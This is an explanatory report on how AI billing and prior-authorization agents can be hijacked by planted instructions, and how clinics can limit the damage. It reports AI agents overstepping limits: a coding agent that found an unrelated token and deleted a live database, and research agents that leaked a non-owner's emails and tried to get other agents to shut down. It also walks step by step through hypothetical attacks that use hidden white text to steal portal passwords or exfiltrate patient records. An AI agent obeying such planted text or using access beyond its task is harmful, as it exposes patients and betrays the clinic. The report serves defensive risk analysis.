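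| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |

Professional testers wrote the attacks, and each scenario allowed ten attempts. The agents ran inside Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product. The safeguards are a feature called auto mode. Its probes scan incoming material for planted instructions before the model acts on it, and a second system blocks actions that look dangerous.

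With the safeguards, Mythos 5 went from failing in more than half the scenarios to failing in none. But auto mode is part of Anthropic's products, and a company that builds its own browser agent on a Claude model may not get the same protection. Unless it has built something similar, the column without safeguards is a better guide to its risk.

With the safeguards, attacks succeeded in none of the 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. The attacks may also have been somewhat out of date. Anthropic explains in the September card that its testers developed the browser attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models.

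The protection also varies by setting. In a July test of general computer use, again through a graphical interface, the probes cut successful attempts against Opus 5 from 0.54% to 0.25%. One of the 14 scenarios failed both with and without the probes. VentureBeat noted in June that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 gave separate rates for each setting, while other developers' cards did not. Without that breakdown, a clinic can't tell whether a low average comes mainly from coding tasks.

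### Why the 94.4% figure doesn't apply

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, published in JAMA Network Open in December 2025, reports a far higher rate. Lee and colleagues simulated conversations between patients and chatbots and inserted hostile text into the patients' messages to make the chatbots give unsafe advice, such as recommending a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy. The attacks succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations, or 94.4%.

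The main experiment used GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, three small models that were already old by then. Their age doesn't fully explain the results, because attacks also succeeded in 14 of 15 conversations in a small additional test with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were leading models in 2025.

The position of the hostile text probably matters more. The researchers put it in the patient's own message, which is where a model's instructions normally come from. An attacker who faxes a letter to a clinic gets text into a document, and developers train models to be suspicious of instructions in documents. The chatbots also had no portal to log in to and no records to send. The study shows that someone who can alter a user's messages can corrupt medical advice, but it doesn't provide a success rate for text planted in a billing agent's documents.

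### What repeated attempts add

An attacker who fails once can send another fax. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

For Opus 5 in the July test, p is 0.002, so 15 attempts should succeed with probability 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0%. The measured rate was 2.0%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, p is 0.031 and the formula gives 37.6%, but the measured rate was 20.0%. The formula overstates the risk for both models, which means that the attempts weren't independent. (For Fable 5.1 the numbers are too small to tell, because rounding the one-attempt rate to 0.1% could account for the whole difference.)

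The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a model never obeys the planted text in nine scenarios out of ten, but obeys it 31% of the time in the tenth. Its average rate for one attempt is 3.1%, the same as Sol's. After 15 attempts at each scenario, an attacker will almost certainly have succeeded in the tenth but will have failed in the other nine, for an overall rate of about 10%. Real models fall between this extreme and one where every attempt has the same independent chance of success.

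The browser results for Opus 5 show this clustering. Attacks succeeded in 3.70% of 1,290 attempts, or about 48 times. All of these successes fell in 11 of the 129 scenarios, where on average more than four in ten attempts succeeded. If the successes had been independent, close to a third of the scenarios would have had at least one.

Tests of older models show that attacks succeed more often when they are repeated. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of a hundred succeeded 63% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the rate for a hundred would have been 99%. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first try and 78.6% of the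 time within 200 tries. Safeguards lowered the 200-try rate only to 57.1%. In a coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

Correlation between outcomes is less reassuring when the attacker has many targets. If someone sends a planted letter to 1,000 clinics whose agents each have a 0.2% chance of obeying it, the expected number of hijacked agents is two, whether or not the outcomes are correlated. With strong correlation, usually no agents would be hijacked, but occasionally a large number would be hijacked at once. Such a large group of hijackings is plausible if many of the clinics use the same vendor, because their agents would then share a model, instructions and probably the same weaknesses.

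### Attackers who adapt

The Gray Swan benchmark replays a fixed set of attacks. A model may resist them because it has learned to recognize familiar tricks, which would help little against a new one. Anthropic makes the same point in both cards, citing *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr and colleagues tuned their attacks to each of 12 published defenses. They beat most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, although the defenses' developers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

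Anthropic uses Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan, to imitate an attacker who improves with practice. Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. In the July card, 0.56% of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. In the September card, this version succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts against Opus 5, and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. With probes switched on, its success rate fell to 18.21%, but it still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

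Anthropic's filters screen for dangerous cybersecurity or biology content and send requests that trigger them to an older model, Opus 4.8. This happens often in coding tests, so the 90.93% from the September tests covers a mixture of models, though Anthropic confirms that some attacks succeeded against Opus 5 itself. Billing work should trigger the filters less often. In the Gray Swan benchmark, fewer than a tenth of Fable 5.1's computer-use and tool-use runs went to the older model.

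Fable 5.1 did much better on the requests it answered itself. The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts overall, but Anthropic traced every success to the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a successful attack. This is the most encouraging result in either card, but it may overstate the model's resistance. Gray Swan trained the original version of Shade against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged against the new ones. If it trained the stronger version in the same way, the result doesn't show how well Fable 5.1 would resist an attacker trained against it. The filters may also have removed the most aggressive attacks before they reached the model.

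Anthropic considers the stronger test highly permissive because the attacker practices on the same scenarios it later attacks. Real attackers don't know how their target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts raise their chance of getting caught. For these reasons, the 90.93% rate in coding scenarios shouldn't be read as a forecast for a clinic.

The argument is weaker for billing agents than for many others, because insurers' forms and letters follow standard formats and many clinics buy the same product from the same vendor. An attacker could sign up for that product, or build a rough copy with the same model, and practice on invented patients until an attack works reliably. The attacker could then send a letter to a real clinic, which would have no series of failed attempts to notice.

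## How a hijacked agent leaks passwords and patient records

A hijacked agent can send an attacker the clinic's password, or it can use its own access to send out patients' records without revealing the password. An attacker who has the password can log in from any computer until the clinic cancels it, even if the clinic has switched off the agent. If the agent doesn't reveal the password, the attacker gets only what the agent fetches and sends, and changing the password does little to stop the leak.

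### When the password leaves

Suppose an attacker forges the letter from Ms. Rowe's physical therapist and sends it to the clinic as a PDF. The agent's login tool returns the portal password to the model, as Silna's does, but this clinic hasn't limited which websites the browser can open. The theft could go like this:

1. The agent fetches the username and password, logs in to the insurer's portal and starts the request for the knee MRI.
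2. It opens the letter. A line in white type says that the insurer now collects therapy records at a new web address, where the clinic should sign in with its usual login.
3. The agent opens that address, which is a copy of the insurer's login page that the attacker runs, and types in the username and password.
4. The attacker's software enters them at the real portal. If the portal wants a one-time code, the fake page asks the agent for one, and the software passes it on before it expires.
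5. The agent goes back to the real portal and submits the MRI request, which the insurer approves.

The attacker can now look up the clinic's patients, requests and claims at that insurer whenever they like, without using the agent, or sell the login to someone else. The clinic has little reason to suspect anything, because the insurer approved Ms. Rowe's request.

To end this theft, the clinic has to change the portal password and make sure the portal ends any attacker session, because a session can stay open after the password changes.

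A domain lock like Silna's would have blocked step 3. A password typed into a portal message instead would help the attacker only if they could read the message.

### When the agent does the fetching

Suppose the model never sees the password and the browser can open only the insurer's portal. The line of white text in the letter instead says the insurer's reviewer needs recent notes from other patients with the same injury, for comparison. The agent searches the health record with its service account, opens the notes of twelve other patients and attaches them to Ms. Rowe's request.

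A hijacked agent is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The name dates from the 1980s and originally described a compiler, a program that translates code, that had permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the place to save some output, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

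Whoever wrote the therapist's letter has no right to read the twelve patients' notes, but the agent does. The health record system checks only whether the agent's account may open each note, and it cannot detect that a letter prompted the request.

### Leaks through channels the clinic allows

The agent sent the twelve patients' notes out through the insurer's portal. The clinic can't block the portal without stopping the agent's work, so an allowlist (a list of the network destinations an agent may contact) would have let the notes through. The agent could also have pasted the notes into a portal message, where they would look like an answer to a clinical question.

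This route is less useful to an attacker than sending the notes to an outside website, because the notes end up at the insurer. The attacker would need a way to read them there, such as a dishonest employee or a stolen portal account that can open the same request. But the leak harms the twelve patients even if the attacker never sees their notes. An insurer that may not cover them now holds their medical details in another person's file, and its staff or software may pass that file on.

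Other permitted channels can also carry data directly to the attacker. If the agent has a fax tool, the planted line might give the attacker's fax number, and restricting the browser would not block the fax.

An employee who checks each request before submission would probably notice twelve extra attachments but could easily miss one page from another patient's chart in the middle of a 60-page file.

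### What each remedy stops

A clinic that discovers a leak may not know at first which kind it has. The usual responses work very differently in the two cases:

| Response | If the attacker has the password | If the agent is misusing its own access |
|---|---|---|
| Change the password and end open sessions | Locks the attacker out | Interrupts the agent until it gets the new password |
| Switch off the agent | Does nothing, because the attacker logs in without it | Stops the leak |
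| Delete the hostile letter and any note the agent saved from it | Does nothing | Stops that text from hijacking the agent again |
| Keep passwords out of the model's context | Comes too late for this password but protects the next one | Does nothing, because the agent can still use the login |
| Let the login open fewer records | Limits what the attacker can read | Limits what the agent can send |

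In the fourth row, Maiti's design for the nine-agent company keeps the secrets in a separate program that adds them to the agent's requests. An attacker who takes over the agent gets, in Maiti's words, "the proxy interface, not the raw credentials", and so can't steal the keys for later use. But the interface still accepts requests from the hijacked agent, so the attacker can read records through it for as long as they control the agent.

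Until the clinic knows which kind of leak it has, the safe course is to switch off the agent and also change its credentials, because doing only one would leave the other kind open.

### Agents that gave away other people's email

Researchers have shown that agents will give private records to people who have no right to them. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make a small group of agents misbehave. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, memory that lasted between sessions, and unrestricted command-line access, and it talked to people on Discord, a chat service. The agents used OpenClaw, the same framework as Maiti's fleet, and ran on either Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6.

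Each agent had an owner, and the researchers tested whether it would also obey other people. In the best-known case, a researcher who was not the owner complained to an agent called Ash about missing emails. He rejected its suggestions, accused it of violating his privacy and said that time was running out. Then he asked for a table of all the emails since the previous day, because that would be faster to search. Ash gave him a file listing the sender's address and subject line for each of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the contents, Ash sent the text of nine emails, also unrelated to him.

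Ash used its own valid access to the mailbox for the wrong person, as a confused deputy does, and leaked no password. The researcher got the emails by asking Ash for them in conversation, not by planting text in a document, so the case doesn't show that a hostile letter would have worked. This is closer to what could happen when a billing agent telephones an insurer or answers portal messages, since the person at the other end can keep pressing the agent.

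A second test is more worrying for prior authorization. The researchers put invented personal details into the mailbox of an agent called Jarvis, and someone other than its owner tried to obtain them. Jarvis refused when asked directly for the Social Security number contained in one email. When the same person asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it unredacted, including the Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details. A billing agent routinely sends whole documents, so it could refuse to reveal a patient's diagnosis and still attach a visit note that contains it.

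The study also tested planted instructions, with mixed results. One researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and save a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" with special rules. When reminded to check the constitution, Ash followed the new rules and tried to get other agents to shut down. In a separate test, an agent refused cruder attempts, in which a researcher hid instructions in encoded text, placed them in an image or wrapped them in fake administrator tags.

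Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do. They didn't record every failed attempt, and they gave the agents far more freedom than a careful hospital would. Anthropic has also released several stronger models since Opus 4.6. The 124 emails are good evidence that an agent can misuse its access in this way, but a clinic can't use them to estimate how likely its own agent is to do so.

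### ForcedLeak

ForcedLeak is closer to Ms. Rowe's letter because the attack starts with text that a stranger submits. The security company Noma found the flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent platform, and reported it on July 28, 2025. It affected customers that used Web-to-Lead, a feature that puts a form on a company's website and saves each entry as a sales lead, according to The Hacker News (2025). Noma rated its severity 9.4 out of 10.

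An attacker would fill in the public form and include instructions for the agent. When an employee later asked the agent an ordinary question about the new entry, the agent would read those instructions along with the rest of the form and follow them. In Noma's demonstration, which Çelebi (2025) describes, the agent sent customer data to a web domain that had expired but was still on Salesforce's allowlist. An attacker who took over that domain could have collected the data without a Salesforce login.

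Salesforce told the news site Salesforce Ben that its patches prevent agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce also secured the expired domain again. These changes block the route Noma used to send data out. They don't stop an agent from reading hostile text in a form or obeying it, and they would be less help to a clinic, whose agent has to send patient records to a trusted address every day.

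Noma demonstrated the ForcedLeak weakness in a commercial product, which makes it stronger evidence than a laboratory test with loosely configured agents. The accounts describe what an attacker could have taken rather than a known theft.

### Keys exposed through a medical scribe

Both of those cases involve misused access. The closest medical example of planted text exposing secrets comes from *The Silent Global Breach* (2026), by the AI security company HiddenLayer. The company examined an AI scribe, a tool that writes up a patient's visit from the conversation, after one of its researchers noticed a doctor using it during an appointment in the fall of 2025. HiddenLayer says its team found a way in within two hours.

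An attacker hides instructions in a referral letter or other outside record. When a clinician imports the record into an AI scribe, the model follows those instructions and writes output that exploits a flaw in the program that turns the scribe's notes into PDFs. That program could read the scribe vendor's internal files and settings, so the attacker could get the vendor's cloud passwords, payment keys and connections to health record systems, including Epic, along with two weeks of conversations between doctors and patients. The attacker could then hide the stolen data in an ordinary-looking PDF.

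The model only had to write something that a program with more access would accept as safe, so it didn't need any of these keys in its context. A billing agent that produces appeal letters or attachments could have a similar weakness, even if its developers have kept every password away from the model.

HiddenLayer sells protection against such attacks, and other researchers can't easily check its account because it doesn't name the scribe. It doesn't report that any attacker used the flaw, despite the word "breach" in the title. HiddenLayer says the scribe handled more than two million patient visits a week, so a real attack could have been very large.

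### No known attack on a live billing agent

There is no public record so far of a prompt injection attack on a live billing or prior authorization agent. The experts Bettelheim cites say only that a hospital agent could be taken over. In 2026, an OpenAI agent retrieved non-public data from Australia's Medicare statistics portal, but neither *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) nor *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports a stolen login or an injected instruction.

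The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that billing agents are safe. A hijacked agent uses its usual account, so its actions look much like its normal work. If an insurer found another patient's notes in Ms. Rowe's request, the clinic might well assume that someone had attached the wrong file, since few people would think to check a therapist's letter for instructions hidden in white text.

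Attackers may also have had little need for injection, because stolen logins have already given them access to medical and business data on a very large scale.

### Stolen logins without injection

The 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a claims clearinghouse, disrupted claims across the country. In *Testimony of Andrew Witty*, Witty (2024), the chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, told Congress that on February 12 criminals used compromised credentials to enter a portal that let staff reach their desktops remotely. The portal didn't require a second authentication factor. The criminals moved on to other systems, copied data, and released the ransomware nine days after they got in.

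When Witty testified, the company didn't yet know how many people the theft had affected. He said only that the stolen files could cover "a substantial proportion of people in America". The figure of about 193 million came later.

The testimony doesn't explain how the criminals got the credentials. A second authentication factor might well have stopped them at the portal. Once they had moved into other systems, changing that one password might not have removed them. During the recovery, UnitedHealth replaced credentials, thousands of laptops and much of Change Healthcare's network.

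The 2025 theft of tokens from Salesloft is more like a theft from an agent vendor. Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat agent that companies connect to their Salesforce accounts. Each connection uses a token that lets Drift read the customer's data. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory from Google's security researchers, reports that attackers stole these tokens and used them from August 8 to at least August 18, 2025.

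The attackers sent their own queries to Salesforce and didn't have to trick the chat agent. They first counted the records of each type, then exported them. In one query, they requested up to 10,000 customer support cases. An agent that reads patient notes one at a time and attaches them to a form would leak data far more slowly.

The advisory says the attackers took data from "numerous" companies but gives no total. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected. On August 9 the attackers also used some of the stolen tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

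Salesloft and Salesforce ended the thief's access to Salesforce on August 20 by canceling all of Drift's tokens there. A company that runs prior authorization agents might find this harder, because its agents often log in with passwords at many separate insurers. If it served 40 clinics that each dealt with a dozen insurers, it would have to change 480 passwords, one portal at a time, and a thief could keep using any it hadn't yet changed.

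Google researchers assessed that the Drift attackers mainly wanted more credentials. The attackers searched the exported data for passwords, cloud keys and access tokens that customers had left in their records. Billing data could also contain credentials, for example if an employee had typed a portal password into the notes on a claim so that a colleague could check its status. If a hijacked agent sent those notes out, the attacker would have a working login as well as the patient's details. A clinic that loses records therefore has to search its own copies for passwords and cancel any it finds, as Larsen and colleagues advised Drift's customers to do.

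## What an attacker gains when the agent can write

The Drift attackers copied data. An attacker who controls an agent with write access could also change records. Ms. Rowe's agent needs write access to file the request, attach her notes and later submit the claim. But the same portal login may also let it replace the clinic's bank account number or create a login for a new employee, which her MRI doesn't require.

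### What each operation is worth

For most of these operations, no attacks through an agent have been publicly reported, so the table describes what would probably happen at a typical insurer. The actions a clinic's login allows vary by portal.

| Operation | What the attacker gains | Who notices first | Can the clinic undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit an authorization request | Approval for care or equipment that nobody ordered | The patient or doctor, when the insurer's notice arrives | Usually, by withdrawing it before anyone bills for it |
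| Alter or cancel an authorization | Disruption, or a threat to use for extortion | The patient or scheduling staff, when the visit falls through | Usually, but the care may come late |
| Submit a claim | Payment for care nobody gave, if the attacker also controls where the money goes | The insurer's fraud checks, or billing staff | The claim, yes; the money, only if someone recovers it |
| Correct a claim | A wrong payment or a denial | Billing staff, from the remittance advice | Usually, with another correction |
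| Upload an attachment | A way to send records out | The insurer's reviewer, or nobody | No, once someone has read it |
| Change contact details | The insurer's future letters, calls and password-reset links | Staff, when expected messages stop | Yes, except for messages already sent |
| Change bank details | The clinic's payments | Whoever compares payments with bank deposits | Sometimes, if the clinic acts within days |
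| Add a portal user | A separate login | Whoever reviews the user list, or nobody | Yes, except for what the new user has read or changed |

An outsider can't profit from a false claim alone, because the insurer pays the clinic. The attacker would also have to change the clinic's bank details or work with someone who bills separately. A dishonest equipment supplier, for instance, might want a clinic's agent to get approval for knee braces that no doctor ordered.

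Recovering money from a false claim is slow. Medicare has to pay claims within a fixed period, and if it later finds one fraudulent, it must pursue whoever billed for it. *The Emerging Risk of AI-Enabled Healthcare Fraud* (Amador Medina, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Medicare began prepayment fraud checks in 2011 but that false billing persists. It also reports that a claim often passes through five to seven systems before the insurer decides on it. A clinic that corrects its own copy may therefore leave the false version in several other systems.

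*Reminder to Protect Medicaid Enrollment Information*, a bulletin from South Carolina's Medicaid agency (SCDHHS), asks providers to review their claims and remittance advice routinely for irregularities. A clinic would probably find a false claim through this review. The review is a much weaker check if the agent that filed the claim also reads the remittance advice.

### Sending data out by changing a record

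An agent that can only read, and can contact only the health record and the portal, has few ways to get a patient's notes to an attacker. With write access, it can attach the notes to a request, as in the earlier example with twelve patients, or change an address so that another system sends the notes.

The hijacked agent could replace the fax number on file for Ms. Rowe's family doctor with the attacker's. If the health record system automatically faxes visit summaries to referring doctors, the attacker will receive her next summary and those of every other patient that doctor refers. The agent never contacts the attacker, so an allowlist on its browser would not prevent this.

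### How criminals redirected insurers' payments

Changing bank details is the write operation with the clearest record of real thefts. In the known cases, criminals used people's accounts or impersonated the account holders, and no AI agent was involved.

*Social Engineering Attacks Targeting IT Help Desks in the Health Sector*, an April 2024 alert from HC3, the US health department's cybersecurity center, describes how an attacker got a hospital's IT help desk to enroll the attacker's own device. The attacker called from a number with a local area code and claimed to be an employee in billing or administration. The attacker knew the employee's ID number and the last four digits of their Social Security number, and said that a broken phone was keeping them from getting login codes.

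Once inside, the criminals looked for logins to insurers' websites. They used these to submit a form that redirected payments, and also emailed payment processors from employees' accounts. The money went to US bank accounts the criminals controlled, then overseas.

A joint FBI and HHS advisory followed on June 24. *Social Engineering Tactics Targeting Healthcare & Public Health Entities and Providers* (2024) dates the campaign to August 2023 and explains that the criminals disguised their activity as normal use of the systems. In some cases they also tried and failed to install malware, but they didn't need it to redirect payments. Neither document gives the number of victims or the total loss.

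Criminals might not need to call the help desk for access if they can manipulate a billing agent, because it already has the insurer logins and often a way to get the login codes. If the agent's account can edit bank details, a planted instruction could tell it to fill in the form that changes them. The model might refuse because a bank change is unrelated to its task, such as requesting authorization for an MRI, and the insurer might check the change before accepting it.

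Those checks vary in strength. *Medicare and Medicaid Payments to Providers Are at Risk of Diversion*, a 2025 report from the health department's inspector general (HHS-OIG), surveyed organizations that process Medicare and Medicaid payments. These organizations most often confirmed bank changes through a verified communication channel or by asking for information that the real provider should know. An agent with access to the clinic's billing records could probably supply much of that information. Two-thirds of the organizations knew that payment-diversion schemes, successful or not, had targeted them.

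In an older case, ten people faced charges over schemes that cost victims more than $11.1 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *10 charged in business email compromise and money laundering schemes*. SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported that more than $4.7 million of this came from Medicare, Medicaid and private insurers. Five state Medicaid programs, two Medicare contractors and two private insurers had allegedly sent the group money owed to hospitals.

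The organization that goes unpaid is often the first to notice a theft, but its warning may not prevent more. HHS-OIG's *HHS’s Grant Payment System Lacked Effective Internal Controls* describes a case involving federal grants rather than insurance payments. Criminals posing as grant recipients changed account and bank details and diverted $7.8 million between March 2023 and January 2024. TechTarget reports that the first victim told the payment system's staff that $643,733 was missing, yet the thieves took about $7 million more over nine months. The system had no effective process for passing the warning on to its leadership or other recipients.

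A billing agent could make a missing payment harder to spot. If it enters payments from the remittance advice, it will record the insurer's payment as received even when the money went to a thief. The error appears only when someone compares the billing system with the clinic's bank deposits. The AHA (2024) advises victims to tell their bank and the FBI immediately, and says that doing so within 72 hours of the diversion has helped recover money. A clinic that checks its deposits once a month would usually miss that window.

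After the June advisory, the AHA also suggested that hospitals require more than one person to authenticate any change to their payment instructions, and that they tell insurers about this requirement.

Criminals are still phoning healthcare staff and help desks, though recent warnings focus more on data theft and extortion than on diverted payments. SC Media's *Health-ISAC warns of ShinyHunters’ increasing attacks on healthcare SSO accounts* (2026) covers a July alert from Health-ISAC, a threat-sharing group for healthcare organizations. The attackers take over single sign-on accounts, which open many applications with one login. IntelFusions' *Fake IT callers steal data from hospitals and law firms* (2026) reports similar research by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team. Unit 42 found that healthcare overtook finance as the most targeted industry in September and stayed at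 the top, alongside finance, in October. It based this ranking on the web addresses that attackers set up to impersonate their targets, so it doesn't measure how many attacks succeeded.

### Changes that outlast the login

In the attacks Unit 42 studied, the caller ends up with the employee's password and a new login device enrolled on the account. If the hospital changes only the password, the attacker's device may stay enrolled. The FBI and HHS list this kind of tampering with login checks among the ways the criminals in the 2024 attacks kept their access.

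A hijacked agent could leave something similar behind on a payer portal. Suppose the planted line in Ms. Rowe's letter tells the agent to add a new colleague to the clinic's portal account and gives an email address. The portal sends an invitation to that address, and the attacker chooses a password. The next day the clinic finds the letter, switches off the agent, changes its password and ends its sessions. The attacker can still log in, because the new account has its own password.

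To remove the attacker, the clinic has to check the user list at every insurer whose portal the agent could open. In 2024, HC3 similarly suggested revalidating everyone with access to payer websites. The attack works only if the agent's login has permission to add users, which a portal may reserve for an administrator. A small practice that gives its agent the office manager's login might grant that permission without realizing it.

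Changed contact details are harder to notice than a new user, and they can defeat the insurer's checks. In a 2025 alert, HHS-OIG told insurers to confirm a requested bank change using the information on file, not the information in the request. This works only if the information on file is correct. An attacker could use the agent to replace the clinic's phone number, wait a few weeks and then request the bank change. The insurer would call the number on file and reach the attacker, even if the clinic had cancelled the agent's login in the meantime.

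North Carolina's Medicaid program protects against part of this problem by verifying requests to change a provider's office administrator, as it does with bank changes, according to *News from NAMD*, a notice from its claims system, NCTracks. Insurers could block the two-step attack by verifying new phone numbers and email addresses in the same way.

### Notes that mislead the next agent

A planted instruction can survive in an agent's own memory, as described earlier. An agent with write access can also write the instruction where other agents and employees will read it, such as in claim notes or a patient's chart.

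Suppose the hijacked agent adds a note to the billing system that Ms. Rowe's insurer now takes appeals at a different fax number, "confirmed by phone". A month later, another agent reads the note while appealing a denied claim for a different patient, and faxes that patient's records to the attacker. The second agent may come from another vendor and may never have seen the hostile letter. It has little reason to doubt a note in the clinic's own system under the name of a trusted account, and an employee would probably believe it too.

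Deleting the letter and clearing the first agent's memory would leave this note in place. The clinic would have to review everything the agent wrote while it was hijacked, which is difficult if the agent shares an employee's login, because the system records what both of them write under one name.

If the insurer uses AI to screen prior authorization requests, a hijacked agent could try to influence the decision by putting hostile text in an attachment.

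Nobody appears to have reported an attack of this kind on a billing system. The closest evidence comes from the *Agents of Chaos* experiment, in which the agent Ash tried to get other agents to shut down.

### PocketOS: a deletion without an attacker

An agent with write access can also do serious damage when nobody is attacking it. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes how Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database on April 24, 2026. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments.

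According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which developers use for testing, when mismatched credentials caused a login error. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. The agent needed a token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed volume deletions, and the volume the agent chose held the production database.

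The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored in the same volume. The next morning, customers arrived to pick up cars from rental companies that had no record of their reservations. PocketOS loaded a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane wrote this account before Railway restored the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway both later confirmed the recovery. Railway had separate disaster backups, and its chief executive said the team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane.

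When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed only the staging environment would be affected. He calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. Written rules clearly didn't prevent the damage. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, unless the user asked for them. The agent later wrote that deleting a database was far worse than running such a command.

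Crane and Railway disagree about whether narrower tokens were available. Crane says every Railway token had full power and that he would never have stored this one if he had known. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He says tokens limited to one workspace or project existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both accounts could be largely right, because the limits he describes restrict where a token works but apparently not which operations it allows. A token restricted to the production project might therefore still have been able to delete the database.

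Billing agents also run into login errors, such as when a portal ends a session because another agent is using the same login. If an agent then searches for another credential, it may find one with far more power than the task needs, like the keys in ordinary files at Maiti's company. The agent at PocketOS used a credential it had found, so giving it a read-only account of its own wouldn't have prevented the deletion. A token that could only manage domains would have prevented it, as would a Railway rule requiring a person to approve each deletion.

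The agent deleted the volume through Railway's programming interface, which erased it immediately and offered no way to undo it. A volume deleted on Railway's website stayed recoverable for 48 hours. Abdelwahab says Railway has since added the same delay to the programming interface. Clinics that switch from portals to insurers' programming interfaces in 2027 should check for a similar gap, since an interface may cancel an authorization without the confirmation step that a portal might require.

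## Keeping passwords and keys out of the model's reach

An agent that never receives a password can't type it into a fake login page. Silna's agents do receive passwords, so the model has to judge where it is safe to enter them. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested that judgment by giving seven models synthetic logins for invented services and asking them to sign in at a web address that was sometimes a phishing page. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest failure rate, submitting account information to the wrong place in 19.9% of phishing runs, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had the highest, at 76.7%.

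The test was harder than some real situations. In half the runs, the model had no official address to compare against, and it couldn't have known one for an invented service. The researchers also counted a login sent to the right address over an unencrypted connection as a leak. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the login in 90.6% of such cases, and these made up more than a third of its leaks.

Written rules helped some models more than others. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini the official address and told it to check, its leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%. In a separate test, agents sorting an inbox were told to release logins only to trusted sites. GPT-5.6 Luna leaked less and finished more of its legitimate tasks. Gemini 3.6 Flash also leaked less, by 10.5 percentage points, but its completion rate for legitimate tasks fell by 56.3 points. Ordinary software can compare two web addresses and get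 the same answer every time, which is a good reason to move both the check and the password outside the model.

### How a credential broker works

A credential broker is a trusted program outside the model that holds the secret and adds it to approved requests. Suppose Ms. Rowe's insurer offers the electronic interface due in 2027, and her clinic's agent wants to know whether a knee MRI needs approval:

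1. Before the agent starts, an administrator stores the clinic's key in the broker and records the address that may receive it.
2. The agent asks the broker to send the question about the MRI through "the insurer connection". It knows the connection's name but not the key.
3. The broker checks that this agent may use the connection and that the request is going to the recorded address.
4. The broker adds the key and sends the request.
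5. The broker receives the insurer's answer, removes any copy of the key from it, and gives the rest to the agent.

Some brokers give the agent a placeholder, a meaningless string that stands in for the key. The agent puts the placeholder in its request, and the broker replaces it with the real key just before sending the request on. If planted text leads the agent to send its key to an attacker's website, the attacker gets only the placeholder.

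A placeholder would also make the most common leak in agent skills harmless, because a script that prints its key would print the placeholder instead. Chen and colleagues judged that an attacker could immediately use 89.6% of the credentials those skills leaked.

The broker has to run somewhere the agent can't read its files or memory. If the agent can run commands as an administrator on the same machine, it may be able to open the broker's store of keys directly.

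### Brokers from the agent platforms

Several companies now offer brokers as part of their agent platforms. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why the company changed its design. Code written by Claude used to run in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only had to plant an instruction that persuaded Claude to read its own settings. Anthropic now keeps the tokens for connected tools in a vault outside the container, and a proxy fetches them when Claude calls a tool. The company considered tokens with narrower permissions an obvious precaution, but one that relied on assumptions about what Claude couldn't do with limited access.

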